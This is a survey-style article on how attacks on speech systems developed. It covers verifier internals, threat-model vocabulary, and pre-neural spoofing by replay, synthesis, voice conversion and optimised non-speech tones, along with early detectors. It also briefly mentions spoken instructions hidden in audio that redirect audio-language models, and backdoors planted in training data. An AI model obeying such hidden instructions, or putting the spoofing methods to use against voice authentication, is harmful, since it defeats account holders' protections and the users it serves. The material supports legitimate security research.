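# How deep learning changed the attacks on speech systems: from speaker verification to audio-language models

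## How speech systems work and how an attacker is described

Speech systems take sound as input and extract information from the speech in it. Automatic speech recognition turns speech into text, as in dictation or a voice assistant. Speaker recognition analyzes the voice instead of the words. *Automatic Speaker Recognition Using Gaussian Mixture Speaker Models* (Reynolds, 1995) divides it into speaker identification, which finds the voice in a known group that best matches a recording, and speaker verification, which decides whether a speaker is who they claim to be. Audio-language models, the most recent kind of speech system, are language models that take sound as input and answer it or act on it.

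Speaker verification protects bank accounts and phones, so people have a reason to attack it, and attacks on it predate the neural networks it now mostly relies on. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025), whose revised text covers publications up to March 2026, dates the first documented attack to the 1990s, when researchers got past early verifiers by replaying a recording. Whether neural networks made speech systems easier to attack, or just different to attack, depends partly on which components they replaced. Following one second of speech through an older system and a newer one shows which ones changed.

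### From sound to features

A speech system begins with feature extraction, which turns a waveform into a compact description. One second of telephone-quality audio contains 8,000 samples, each a number for the air pressure at one instant. These numbers are hard to compare directly because a person who says the same word twice produces two quite different lists.

Reynolds, Quatieri and Dunn (2000), in *Speaker Verification Using Adapted Gaussian Mixture Models*, describe a verifier from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that had been the basis of the best systems in the evaluations of NIST, the US standards institute, since 1996. Its software slides a 20-millisecond window along the recording in steps of 10 milliseconds, which gives 99 overlapping frames for the customer's one second, and throws away frames that hold only silence or noise. Each remaining frame goes through four calculations:

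1. A discrete Fourier transform measures how much of each frequency the frame contains.
2. A bank of mel filters adds up the energy in bands that widen as the frequency rises, because human hearing is coarser for high sounds. On the mel scale a frequency of $f$ hertz becomes $2595\log_{10}(1+f/700)$, so the step from 100 to 200 hertz spans about 133 mels and the step from 3,000 to 3,100 only about 30.
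3. A logarithm compresses the energies, roughly as the ear compresses loudness.
4. A discrete cosine transform summarises the shape of the resulting curve in a short list of coefficients.

The output is a set of mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. Most systems also record how fast each coefficient is changing. Including these rates, *Front-End Factor Analysis for Speaker Verification* (Dehak, Kenny and colleagues, 2011) uses 60 numbers per frame, or a little under 6,000 for one second of speech.

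Engineers wrote these formulas by hand, and training does not change them. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a 2020 survey of attacks on speech systems by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, points out that the formulas only approximate human hearing. Two sounds can therefore be very different to a person and nearly identical after feature extraction. An attacker who exploits this gap needs to know little about the model that follows, because many models use the same feature extraction.

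### The classical verifier

Each frame is now a point in a space of 60 dimensions, and a person's speech makes a cloud of such points. A Gaussian mixture model describes the cloud as a sum of many overlapping bell-shaped densities:

$$p(x\mid\lambda)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is one frame, each $p_i$ is a bell curve with its own centre and spread, the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and $\lambda$ stands for all the weights, centres and spreads. Loosely speaking, each bell curve covers one broad type of speech sound.

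The verifier of Reynolds and colleagues contains two such models. The universal background model describes speech in general. For the 1999 evaluation, they trained 1,024 bell curves on an hour of male speech and 1,024 on an hour of female speech, then pooled them into a model of 2,048. In their experience, six hours of speech did no better than one. The speaker model starts as a copy of the background model. During enrolment, when the genuine customer supplies sample speech, the software shifts the copy towards her voice. Bell curves that cover many of her frames move a lot, and the others stay roughly where they were.

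When a caller later claims to be this customer, the system computes the log-likelihood ratio, here averaged over the $n$ frames of the call:

$$\Lambda=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\log p(x_t\mid\lambda_{\text{speaker}})-\log p(x_t\mid\lambda_{\text{background}})\Big]$$

A positive score means that the speaker model fits the call better than the background model, which represents speech in general. If the average log-likelihoods were −48.2 under the speaker model and −49.0 under the background model, the score would be 0.8. The system accepts the caller when the score reaches a threshold $\theta$ and rejects her otherwise.

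The sum treats every frame separately, so reordering the frames would not change the score. Evans, Kinnunen and colleagues (2014), in *Speaker Recognition Anti-spoofing*, regard this as a lost opportunity, because the sequence of sounds might have given some protection against spoofing. Spoofing means presenting replayed, imitated, converted or synthetic speech as a genuine speaker's. Hidden Markov models account for order by describing speech as a chain of states, each with its own distribution of frames and its own probabilities of moving to the next state. Designers used them for text-dependent verification, where the system knows in advance which phrase the caller should say. For text-independent verification, where the caller may say anything, Reynolds and colleagues report that hidden Markov models had shown no advantage over Gaussian mixtures.

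### Thresholds and errors

Someone has to choose $\theta$, and the choice trades one kind of mistake for another. Take ten calls from genuine customers and ten from impostors who simply speak in their own voices, with these invented scores:

- genuine: 0.91, 0.86, 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.69, 0.64, 0.58, 0.49, 0.41
- impostors: 0.66, 0.55, 0.47, 0.42, 0.36, 0.31, 0.27, 0.22, 0.15, 0.08

The false acceptance rate is the share of impostor attempts that the system accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects.

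| Threshold | Impostors accepted | Genuine callers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.60 | 10% | 30% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 50% |

At a threshold of 0.50, the false acceptance and false rejection rates are the same, so this system has an equal error rate of 20%. Researchers like this figure because they can compare systems without agreeing on a threshold. A bank would probably choose a higher threshold, perhaps 0.60, to accept fewer impostors, even though it would also reject more genuine customers.

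If the ten impostors play recordings or synthetic speech that raise each of their scores by 0.30, the system accepts eight of them instead of two at the threshold of 0.50, while genuine callers notice no difference. Evans and colleagues describe spoofing this way, as an attempt to push impostor scores towards those of genuine speakers and so raise the false acceptance rate. Raising the threshold to 0.70 still lets four of the ten through and now rejects half of the genuine callers. An equal error rate measured on impostors who make no effort to deceive the system is therefore a poor measure of its resistance to spoofing.

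Identification determines who is speaking without a claimed identity to check. Kamel and colleagues distinguish closed-set identification, which always picks someone from the known group, from open-set identification, which can also decide that the speaker is none of them. Closed-set identification is the simplest form and has no threshold, so it matches even a stranger to someone in the group.

### From mixtures to embeddings

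By 2011 the leading verifiers had stopped comparing whole mixtures. Suppose one takes the background model, adapts it to a single recording, and writes the centres of all its bell curves one after another. With 2,048 bell curves in 60 dimensions, this "supervector" has 122,880 entries. Most of them vary together from one recording to the next, and Dehak and colleagues used that to compress the description:

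$$M=m+Tw$$

$M$ is the supervector of the recording, $m$ is the supervector of the background model, and $T$ is a matrix estimated once from a large collection of speech. The remaining term, $w$, is the i-vector, which has only 400 numbers in their system. It is an early speaker embedding, a vector computed from speech so that vectors from the same person's recordings lie close together.

To compare an enrolled i-vector $w_1$ with a new one $w_2$, they took the cosine of the angle between them:

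$$\text{score}=\frac{w_1\cdot w_2}{\|w_1\|\,\|w_2\|}$$

In two dimensions, an enrolled vector (3, 4) and a new vector (6, 8) point the same way and score 1. The enrolled vector scores 0.96 against (4, 3) and 0 against (4, −3). Length does not affect the score, which Dehak and colleagues thought helpful because they believed that the recording session and the telephone channel mainly affect length. The system then compares the score with a threshold, as before. With further processing to remove channel effects, they reached an equal error rate of 1.12% on men's English calls in the 2008 NIST evaluation.

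Unlike the methods above, *X-Vectors* (Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues, 2018) uses a neural network to compute the embedding. The network receives 24 mel-band energies per frame. Its first five layers work on short stretches of speech, up to 15 frames at a time, and produce 1,500 values for each frame. A pooling layer then computes the mean and standard deviation of each value over the entire recording, which gives 3,000 numbers regardless of the recording's length. Another layer reduces these to the 512 numbers that make up the x-vector.

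Developers train the network on a different task, identifying which of several thousand training speakers produced each chunk of about three seconds of speech. They then remove the layers that classify speakers and keep those that produce the embedding, which also works for people who were not in the training data.

Kamel and colleagues describe modern verifiers as end-to-end, with all steps from pre-processing to speaker modelling in a single pipeline. The x-vector system is only partly end-to-end, because fixed formulas compute its input and a separately trained statistical classifier, probabilistic linear discriminant analysis, compares the embeddings. Snyder and colleagues mention an earlier system, trained on the phrase "OK Google", that learned the embedding and the comparison jointly.

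The x-vector network outperformed the i-vector because it gained more from extra training data. On a test set of English speech from videos, an x-vector system trained on the original recordings had an equal error rate of 9.40%, against 9.29% for an ordinary i-vector system. Snyder and colleagues then added copies of the training recordings with noise and echo, along with speech from more than a thousand celebrities. The rates fell to 4.16% for x-vectors and 7.45% for i-vectors. By the 2018 NIST evaluation, very deep versions of the x-vector network clearly outperformed the i-vector, as Villalba, Chen and colleagues (2019) reported in *State-of-the-Art Speaker Recognition for Telephone and Video Speech*.

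### From sound to text

Automatic speech recognition turns the same sort of features into words. Older recognisers give each phoneme (a distinct unit of sound in a language) its own small hidden Markov model, join these models into words, and search for the word sequence that best fits the frames. Many recognisers of the 2010s were hybrids that kept the hidden Markov models but used a neural network to score the frames. Kaldi, an open-source toolkit that attack researchers have often targeted, includes recognisers of this type.

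A newer design has one network output the text directly. A second of speech makes about a hundred frames and perhaps fifteen letters, and nobody has labeled which frames belong to which letter. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) avoids the need for these labels. For every time step, the network outputs a probability for each letter and for an additional "blank" symbol. To turn a string of symbols into text, the software merges repeated symbols and then deletes blanks. The six-step string c, c, a, a, a, t becomes "cat", the example word in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, an online explainer. The two l's in "hello" need a blank between them, or the software would merge them.

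Many strings, known as alignments, give the same text, and the probability of the text is the sum over all of them. Take two time steps and a single letter, with invented probabilities of 0.4 for "a" and 0.6 for the blank at each step. The alignments are:

- a, a: 0.16
- a, blank: 0.24
- blank, a: 0.24
- blank, blank: 0.36

The most likely single alignment is two blanks, but the text "a" has a total probability of 0.64. Taking the most likely symbol at every step would give the wrong answer here, so recognisers use a procedure such as beam search, which keeps several candidate texts as it moves through the recording.

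Training raises the summed probability of the correct transcript. An attacker can use the same calculation to find changes to a recording that make some other text more probable. This is the basis of adversarial audio, which is audio altered by optimisation so that a model misinterprets it while people notice little or nothing.

### Describing an attacker

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, a claim that someone "broke" a speech system means little. Papers on speech used to leave much of the threat model implicit. Abdullah and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary whose main terms are goal, knowledge, queries and medium.

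An attacker's goal can be targeted or untargeted. If a recording contains the word "lock", an untargeted attacker succeeds with any other transcript. A targeted attacker needs a particular one, such as "open", which may be harder to get than the similar-sounding "clock". In verification, a targeted attack aims at one person's account. Kamel and colleagues consider this harder because the attacker has to reach a particular place in the embedding space, while an untargeted attacker only has to cross some boundary.

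Abdullah and colleagues divide a system into five parts: the task and its training data, pre-processing, feature extraction, the model, and decoding into text. They grade attackers by how many of these parts each attacker knows. Kamel and colleagues use three of the same words with different meanings.

| | Abdullah and colleagues | Kamel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | knows all five parts | has the architecture, parameters, gradients and training data |
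| Grey-box | knows some of the parts | sees confidence scores, but no internals |
| Black-box | knows only the task | sees only accept or reject |
| No-box | knows none of the parts | no such category |

In one no-box example, a person expects a surveillance system to record and transcribe her phone calls. She has no access to the system and never sees a transcript, so she cannot find out whether her attack worked.

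The mismatch in the middle rows causes confusion. If an attacker knows only that a service transcribes English, but receives a confidence score with every answer, the attack is black-box by the definitions of Abdullah and colleagues and grey-box by those of Kamel and colleagues. Abdullah and colleagues are not entirely consistent either. They class one attack as grey-box because it needs the model's output probabilities, although their scheme treats the type of output separately. It is safer to read "black-box" as meaning only that the attacker sees outputs and no internals, and to check in each case what those outputs contain. A single label ("lock") gives the attacker much less information than a distribution (90% "lock", 7% "look", 3% "lokk").

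A query is one input sent to the system and the output it returns. The number of queries matters because many services charge for each one, and because sending too many may alert the defender. Abdullah and colleagues found that attacks that exploit the signal processing needed no more than about 15 queries for each piece of attack audio, while attacks that estimate a hidden model's gradients from its outputs needed hundreds of thousands.

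The medium is the path from the attacker's audio to the system. Over the line, the system receives the audio as a digital signal and nothing is lost. Over the air, a loudspeaker plays the audio and a microphone picks it up, and echo, background noise and cheap hardware can each destroy delicate changes to the signal. Abdullah and colleagues treat the telephone network as a separate medium because compression and lost packets damage the signal there too, while Kamel and colleagues count telephone calls as over the line. An attack that works on a clean file may fail completely across a room. Results over the air are most informative when the authors also report the distance, equipment and noise level.

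The vocabulary from 2020 covers only attacks on a finished system. Its authors acknowledge this gap and say they knew of no published attempt to poison the training data of a speech model. Kamel and colleagues, who had several more years of literature to draw on, separate attacks by phase. An inference-phase attack feeds input to a system already in use, and most reported attacks on voice authentication are of this kind. A training-phase attack corrupts the data or the training process, for example to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker usually has to be an insider or have access to a source of training data. The effect lasts as long as the model is in service, and tests on clean recordings may well miss it.

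Speech systems that don't use neural networks can also be trained, though. Reynolds and colleagues trained their background model on pooled recordings, which somebody could have tampered with.

### Three senses of "new"

People who call an attack on speech systems new can mean quite different things by it.

**An attack by spoken instruction needs a component that can follow instructions, which earlier systems lacked.** Kamel and colleagues warn that instructions hidden in a recording can redirect an audio-language model. A Gaussian mixture verifier can't be redirected this way because it turns every sentence into a score, whatever the sentence says.

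**The attack would have worked earlier, but nobody had tried it.** Attacks on feature extraction are good candidates, since mel-frequency cepstral coefficients were standard long before deep learning. Abdullah and colleagues list one that succeeded against twelve systems, including some labeled as hidden Markov models. This is only suggestive, because their table also gives that label to hybrids that contain a neural network.

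**The attack was already known and became easier.** Synthetic speech belongs in this category, at least in part. Evans and colleagues report an experiment with 284 speakers in which a synthesiser based on hidden Markov models raised the false acceptance rate of a Gaussian mixture verifier to 86%. Kamel and colleagues say that by the early 2020s the speech an impersonator needed from the target had dropped from hours to seconds. The drop may be smaller than this suggests, because according to Evans and colleagues, the better synthesisers of 2014 already needed relatively little speech from the target. They adapted a model built from other people's voices.

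A practical way to tell these apart is to ask whether the attack would still work, and how much effort it would take, if an older component replaced the neural network. The answer is not obvious for adversarial audio. Abdullah and colleagues argue that the properties that make neural networks easy to train also make them easy to attack. But a Gaussian mixture is also a smooth function of its input, so an attacker could in principle compute how to alter a recording to fool it. Abdullah and colleagues noted in 2020 that hardly anyone had attacked hidden Markov models this way, and that nobody therefore knew how vulnerable those models were.

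## Attacks on speaker verification before neural networks (1990s–2015)

For most of the 1990s, researchers tested speaker verification on impostors who were not trying to imitate anyone. They took recordings of many people, compared each recording with everyone else's speaker model, and counted how often the system accepted the wrong person. This was convenient because one collection of recordings supplied both the genuine attempts and thousands of impostor attempts. But the impostors had never heard the people they were compared with, so the tests measured only how often strangers happened to sound alike.

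Two papers at the 1999 Eurospeech conference examined deliberate attacks on speaker verifiers. Genoud and Chollet (1999), in *Deliberate imposture*, noted that large verifiers with a fixed phrase had reached false acceptance rates of about 1%, mostly against speakers who "don't really try to fool the system". They built two programs for deliberate attacks. The first used automatic speech recognition to locate the phonemes in recordings of a customer and joined them into the customer's password. The second altered one person's voice to resemble another's. Lindberg and Blomberg (1999), in *Vulnerability in speaker verification*, defined a worst case in which the impostor knows a lot about the victim and the system, and tested their own verifier with spliced, resynthesised and fully synthetic versions of the customer's speech.

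Van Leeuwen (2003), in *Speaker verification systems and security considerations*, argued that the security of a verifier is the amount of work needed to break into it. He considered a system with almost no errors to be of very little use if someone could defeat it with a tape recording of the customer's voice.

Evans and colleagues sort the attacks of the period into four methods.

| Method | Speech needed from the victim | What it reproduces | Can it say a new sentence? |
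|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Enough to listen to and practise | Mostly melody, rhythm and speaking style | Yes |
| Replay | A recording, with the right words if the system expects a fixed phrase | The victim's actual voice, plus traces of the recorder and loudspeaker | Only by splicing |
| Speech synthesis | One sentence to several minutes | The spectral features that verifiers use, sometimes pitch | Yes |
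| Voice conversion | Recordings, often of sentences the attacker also reads | Mainly the same spectral features | Yes |

### Imitation

The evidence that imitating someone's voice fools speaker verification systems is weak and somewhat contradictory, although imitation needs no equipment and often fools people.

*Can a Professional Imitator Fool a GMM-Based Speaker Verification System?* reports that a professional who knew how to imitate the particular customers failed to get past a Gaussian mixture verifier, even where human listeners could not tell his attempts from the genuine voices. Knowing the words of the genuine recording helped him, but not enough. In *I-vectors meet imitators*, González Hautamäki, Kinnunen and colleagues (2013) had one Finnish professional impersonate five well-known Finns. His imitations slightly raised the false acceptance rate of an i-vector verifier, but the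 researchers considered this a small problem compared with playback or voice conversion.

The likely reason is that imitators copy different features of speech from the ones verifiers measure. Mimics exaggerate a person's melody, habits and choice of words. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients describe the spectrum of speech over a few hundredths of a second, which depends heavily on the shape of the vocal tract. An imitator can move his tongue and lips differently, but he cannot change the anatomy of his vocal tract. Evans and colleagues found studies that disagree on whether imitators manage to shift their formants (the resonances of the vocal tract) towards the target's.

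Some attempts at imitation succeeded. Lau, Wagner and Tran (2004), in *Vulnerability of Speaker Verification to Voice Mimicking*, tested two imitators against 138 speakers from a standard database. Both could pass as speakers whose voices already resembled their own, but not as others, and finding those speakers required a speaker recognition system. Evans and colleagues cite further work in which imitation raised the false acceptance rate from near zero to between 10% and 60%. An imitator can also practise against a verifier. Zetterholm, Elenius and Blomberg (2005), in *A case study of impersonation from a security systems point of view*, trained a professional imitator on two target voices. He listened to the voices, saw the verifier's scores for his attempts, or both, and his scores rose significantly.

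An attacker's choice of victim may therefore matter more than his talent for mimicry. Van Leeuwen used the field's terms "lambs" for customers whom many people can pass for and "wolves" for people who can pass for many customers. Pairing a wolf with a lamb could make an attack much more likely to succeed. Vestman, Kinnunen and colleagues later simulated a version of this plan in *Voice Mimicry Attacks Assisted by Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019). They used a public verifier to match six recruited attackers with similar-sounding targets, then attacked a different, closed system.

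With only one or a few imitators in each study, it is hard to say how common a dangerous one would be.

### Replay and the prompted sentence

Replay is the easiest of the four methods, and it is among the most effective against a verifier that accepts any phrase or always expects the same one. In the first replay experiment that Evans and colleagues describe, attackers joined recorded digits and presented them to a verifier based on hidden Markov models. The false acceptance rate rose from 1% to 89% for male speakers and from 5% to 100% for female speakers. In another experiment, attackers recorded the victim from a distance and played the result down a telephone line, and the equal error rate rose from 1% to almost 70%. Effects this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact percentages are unreliable because these studies typically had no more than 15 speakers.

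The usual defence against replayed recordings was to ask the caller to say a randomly chosen sentence, then check both the voice and the words. The attacker couldn't know in advance which sentence to record, and a recording of the customer saying something else would fail the check on the words.

Prompting speakers to say a given phrase protects against recordings only if the set of possible prompts is large. If all prompts are strings of digits, an attacker can assemble any of them from ten recorded words. The joins may reveal the splicing, because people blend each word into the next, so the end of "six" sounds different before "seven" than before "eight". Van Leeuwen pointed out that a patient attacker could record enough of the victim's calls to collect all 100 pairs of digits, including the transitions.

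Other defences were designed to detect the recording itself. One stored earlier calls and rejected any new call that matched one of them too closely, since nobody says a sentence exactly the same way twice. Others looked for the acoustic traces of a second microphone and a loudspeaker. In one test that Evans and colleagues describe, replay raised a verifier's equal error rate to 40%, and the better of two such detectors reduced it to 10%. However, engineers had designed verifiers to ignore differences between telephones so that they could verify customers accurately on any of them. A verifier designed this way may also ignore the traces of a loudspeaker.

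### Synthetic speech

Prompting does not stop a machine that can say any sentence in the victim's voice. In 1999 few people worried about this, because synthetic speech sounded poor and engineers could not easily make it sound like a chosen person. *On the Security of HMM-Based Speaker Verification Systems Against Imposture* (Masuko, Hitotsumatsu and colleagues, 1999) tested whether it was already good enough to fool such systems.

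Their verifier was of the prompted kind. For each customer it stored a hidden Markov model of every phoneme. Given a prompt, it joined the phoneme models into a model of the whole sentence, $\lambda_s$, and built a second sentence model, $\lambda_{\text{all}}$, from the speech of all customers. The score of a recording $O$ was

$$L=\log P(O\mid\lambda_s)-\log P(O\mid\lambda_{\text{all}})$$

which is the log-likelihood ratio of the Gaussian mixture verifier again, with the order of the sounds now taken into account.

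The synthesiser used nearly the same method in reverse. Like the verifier, it joined phoneme models of the customer's speech into a sentence model. The verifier computed how probable an utterance's features were under its model, whereas the synthesiser computed the most probable sequence of features under a separate model and turned them into sound.

A small example shows why that helps the attacker. Suppose the verifier models one coefficient of a vowel as a bell curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The log-likelihood of a frame with value $x$ is then a constant minus $(x-5)^2/2$. Four frames of the victim's real speech, with values 4, 6, 5 and 3.5, lose 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 1.125, or 0.53 on average. The synthesiser, trained on little of the victim's speech, puts the centre at 5.5 and outputs that value for every frame. Each frame loses only 0.125, so the synthetic speech fits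 the verifier's model better than the victim's real speech does. The background model complicates this in practice, but the attacker's model can be fairly rough and still do well.

The experiment used 20 male Japanese speakers, ten as customers and ten as impostors, each with 150 sentences. Masuko and colleagues trained the verifier on 50 sentences per customer, took the synthesiser's training material from another 50, and tested on the last 50. Against the ten human impostors the verifier had a false acceptance rate of 0%, while rejecting 7.2% or 9.8% of genuine attempts depending on the size of the phoneme models. They then trained the synthesiser on one, three or five sentences from each customer. **With a single sentence, the false acceptance rate for synthetic speech exceeded 70%.**

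One sentence does not contain every phoneme, so the synthesiser filled the gaps with models trained on the ten impostors. In a control experiment, speech built entirely from the impostors' models was accepted 0% of the time, so the attack depended on the customer's sentence. Sound quality mattered little. The synthesiser used only white noise as its sound source, so its output had no pitch, but the system still accepted it. A stricter threshold could not have solved the problem, because the scores of synthetic speech overlapped with those of the customer.

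Masuko and colleagues admitted that their conditions might be unrealistic. The attacker and verifier used the same list of phonemes and the same phonetic transcriptions of the prompts, and there were only 20 speakers. They also left out the check that the speaker had said the right words, because every test recording contained them.

Since the fake speech had no pitch, Masuko, Tokuda and Kobayashi (2000) added a pitch check to the verifier and tested it with ten speakers in *Imposture Using Synthetic Speech Against Speaker Verification Based on Spectrum and Pitch*. In their simplest set-up, this cut the equal error rate for pitchless synthetic speech from 82% to 36%, but the rate rose to 87% when they gave the synthesiser pitch as well. More detailed phoneme models in the verifier lowered these figures, but synthetic speech with pitch, made with equally detailed models, still produced an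 equal error rate of 55.6%, compared with 1.8% for human impostors.

De Leon, Pucher and colleagues (2012) repeated the attack on a much larger scale with a better synthesiser in *Evaluation of Speaker Verification Security and Detection of HMM-based Synthetic Speech*. The 86% that Evans and colleagues report comes from this experiment, which used 283 people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. It used two verifiers that accept any text: a Gaussian mixture verifier and a support vector machine, which separates one speaker's supervectors from everyone else's.

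| | Gaussian mixture | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate, human speech | 0.284% | 0.002% |
| Synthetic speech accepted | 85.5% | 81.3% |

The support vector machine was more than a hundred times better than the Gaussian mixture by the conventional measure, but about as bad against synthetic speech. The recordings were very clean, which lowered the equal error rates. The attacker had between 73 seconds and 27 minutes of speech per target, which De Leon and colleagues concede is sometimes more than anyone could realistically collect. The attacker in the 1999 experiment had a single sentence. The later result is more convincing mainly because it covers more speakers.

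### Voice conversion

A voice converter starts from the attacker's own speech and changes it to resemble the victim's. The simplest way to see how this works is the source-filter model, which treats speech as a sound source (the buzz of the vocal cords or the hiss of breath) shaped by a filter (the vocal tract). If the attacker's speech has the spectrum $Y(f)$ at frequency $f$, and his vocal tract and the victim's have the responses $H_y(f)$ and $H_x(f)$, the converter computes

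$$Y'(f)=\frac{|H_x(f)|}{|H_y(f)|}\,Y(f)$$

If the attacker's vocal tract amplifies a frequency by a factor of 2 and the victim's amplifies it by a factor of 3, the converter multiplies the attacker's signal at that frequency by 1.5. The words, timing and melody remain the attacker's. This weakens the attack against a human listener but has almost no effect on a verifier that relies mainly on the spectrum.

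Many voice converters learn to turn the attacker's voice into the victim's from pairs of recordings in which both say the same sentences. Software aligns each pair frame by frame and fits a function that maps the attacker's features to the victim's. Getting such pairs is harder than stealing a recording, although some methods don't need matching sentences.

The results of voice conversion attacks varied with the converter and the verifier. Evans and colleagues describe one experiment in which conversion raised the equal error rate from 10% to over 60% with no audible sign of manipulation. They also wrote that verifiers of the time were "essentially 'deaf'" to conversion artefacts that people could easily hear. In an experiment on telephone speech with such artefacts, all five verifiers accepted more impostors after conversion, and the false acceptance rate of the most robust one rose from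 3% to over 17%.

In 2014, Evans and colleagues still rated the accessibility of speech synthesis and voice conversion as only medium, because no commercial product would copy a chosen person's voice. A 2015 study by Mukhopadhyay, Shirvanian and Saxena at the University of Alabama at Birmingham suggested that this barrier was already low. They used Festvox, an existing voice-building toolkit, with about five minutes of the victim's speech collected online. According to a press report quoted in *Automated voice impersonation*, more than 80% of the fake voices got past verification software like that used by many banks. That success rate is close to what De Leon and colleagues had measured with a state-of-the-art synthesiser, but more people could now carry out the attack, even before neural voice cloning.

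### Signals that do not sound like speech

All four methods produce sound that resembles the victim's voice. In 2003, van Leeuwen noticed that this resemblance might not be necessary. A verifier compares features, so an attacker who knew the system in detail could compose a signal with the right features whether or not it was speech, though he thought the idea "only of academic interest".

Alegre, Vipperla and colleagues (2012), in *On the Vulnerability of Automatic Speaker Recognition to Spoofing Attacks*, carried out a version of it. Their procedure had four steps:

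1. Score every frame of a recording of the victim with a verifier of one's own, and find the five consecutive frames with the highest average score. They cover about 60 milliseconds.
2. Separate each frame into a sound source and a vocal-tract filter, as in voice conversion.
3. Search for filter settings that raise the score further. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many candidates, combines and varies them, and repeats this for up to 50 rounds.
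4. Repeat the resulting fragment until it is long enough to count as a recording.

Alegre and colleagues made a tone that nobody would mistake for a person talking for each of 201 male speakers, and tested the tones on two verifiers. The equal error rate rose from 8.5% to 77.3% for a Gaussian mixture verifier, and from 4.8% to 64.3% for a stronger system based on factor analysis, the family of methods that led to the i-vector. Rates above 50% mean that the tones tended to score higher than the genuine speakers. Under the same conditions, voice conversion raised the rates to only 32.6% and 24.8%, respectively.

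This attack resembles adversarial audio in some respects, although neither the attacker nor the verifier uses a neural network. The attacker tries to maximise the verifier's score, and works on his own verifier before attacking another, which is an early case of transfer.

But the transfer was fairly easy, because the attacker's verifier and both targets used the same features and software toolkit. One target differed from the attacker's verifier only in the speech used to train its background model. Alegre and colleagues say their approach needs no prior knowledge of the target system, but concede that this was not strictly true of their experiments. The attacker also had up to seven telephone conversations from each victim. The attack searched by trial and selection without computing gradients, and gradient attacks on Gaussian mixture verifiers came later.

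The larger difference is that adversarial audio is meant to sound ordinary to a person, while these tones would alarm anyone who listened. The tones show that a verifier can give a very high score to a sound that is nothing like the customer's voice, but Alegre and colleagues left for future work whether an attacker could hide such a sound inside normal speech. Requiring the speaker to say a prompted sentence would also stop an attack that only repeats a 60-millisecond fragment.

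A crude check on whether the input is speech should catch it too. In *Spoofing countermeasures for the protection of automatic speaker recognition systems*, Alegre, Vipperla and Evans (2012) tried two defences that they called trivial, one based on how the signal changes over time and one on voice quality. Evans and colleagues later reported that the first defence detected all the attacks, because the tones do not vary over time as genuine speech does.

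### Early detectors

One of the first detectors of synthetic speech also looked for a lack of variation. In *A robust speaker verification system against imposture*, Satoh, Masuko and colleagues (2001) measured how much the log-likelihood changes from each frame to the next and averaged the changes. In the vowel example above, the log-likelihoods of the genuine frames change by 0, 0.5 and 1.125, or 0.54 on average, while those of the synthetic frames do not change. Real synthesisers produce some variation, but one that always chooses the most probable features tends to produce speech that is too smooth. Satoh and colleagues treated a low average as a sign of synthesis, which greatly reduced the false acceptance rate without significantly increasing errors on natural speech.

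But when De Leon and colleagues tried the same measure on their newer synthesiser, which deliberately restored some of the natural variation, the values for human and synthetic speech overlapped too much for the measure to be useful.

They turned to phase instead. A voiced sound is a sum of waves at multiples of one basic frequency, and the phase of each wave is the point it has reached in its cycle at a given moment. People hardly notice phase, so the vocoder, the component that turns features into a waveform, usually fills it in by a simple rule. The detector compares the phase $\Phi_k$ of the $k$-th wave with that of the first:

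$$\text{RPS}_k=\Phi_k-k\,\Phi_1$$

In genuine speech, these relative phases form patterns that the vocoder's rule does not reproduce. When trained on synthetic speech in each customer's voice, the detector classified every test recording correctly and cut the acceptance of fakes from over 81% to 0%. A bank would be unlikely to build a synthetic copy of each customer's voice to train its detector, so De Leon and colleagues also tried training on human recordings passed through the vocoder, which are easier to produce. With an adjusted threshold, this version let through 2.5% of the fakes, and the acceptance of genuine speech fell to about 97%.

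These results assumed that the attacker and defender used the same vocoder. When the detector was trained on speech from a different, simpler vocoder, its accuracy on synthetic speech fell from 90.1% to 6.3%. With a third vocoder, it fell to 50%. De Leon and colleagues describe these tests as informal.

Detectors of converted speech had the same limitation. Alegre, Amehraye and Evans (2013), in *Spoofing Countermeasures to Protect Automatic Speaker Verification from Voice Conversion*, caught almost all the converted recordings in their test by looking for a shift that the converter applied to consecutive frames. They wrote that this used knowledge of the attack "in an admittedly unrealistic sense".

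In *Spoofing and countermeasures for automatic speaker verification*, Evans, Kinnunen and Yamagishi (2013) concluded that all the published defences depended to some degree on knowing the attack or the system under attack, so their reported performance was optimistic at best. They called for shared data containing many kinds of spoofed speech, which the ASVspoof evaluations later set out to provide. In *Anti-Spoofing for Text-Independent Speaker Verification*, Wu, De Leon and colleagues (2016) tested three verifiers against five speech synthesisers and eight voice converters. They separated "known" attackers, whose output was used to train the detectors, from "unknown" ones.

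### What the attacker had to know

The typical attacker of this period wants to get into one particular person's account. He has recordings of that person's speech and a way to reproduce the voice, and he doesn't need the verifier's parameters or scores. In principle a single attempt may be enough. The attack succeeds because the fake resembles the victim's voice in the ways that verifiers generally measure. Masuko and colleagues gave their synthesiser different features from the verifier's, and this made little difference to the attack's success.

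Some attacks did use knowledge of the system or access to a verifier. Lindberg and Blomberg assumed an attacker who knew the system, Zetterholm and colleagues let their impersonator practise on a verifier's scores, and Alegre and colleagues needed a similar verifier to optimise their tones against. In the first two cases, knowledge of the system helped the attacker imitate a person, while the tones replaced imitation altogether.

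Van Leeuwen asked whether a verifier's security should depend on hiding its algorithm or, as in cryptography, on protecting a key, in this case the stored speaker models. Neither kind of secrecy would stop an attacker who needs only the customer's voice. In Identity Week's *Experts warn of morphing threat to voice biometrics*, Saxena pointed out that people leave traces of their voices in restaurants, in public talks and on the telephone.

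## Unintelligible and inaudible commands to voice assistants (2015–2021)

By 2015, hundreds of millions of phones and watches could recognise speech. Assistants such as Apple's Siri and Google Now turned a spoken command into text and then placed the call, sent the message or opened the web page. Most assistants did not check who had spoken, so attackers did not have to imitate anyone's voice with the recordings and synthesisers that attacks on speaker verification required. Their main problem was that the phone's owner might hear the command and cancel it.

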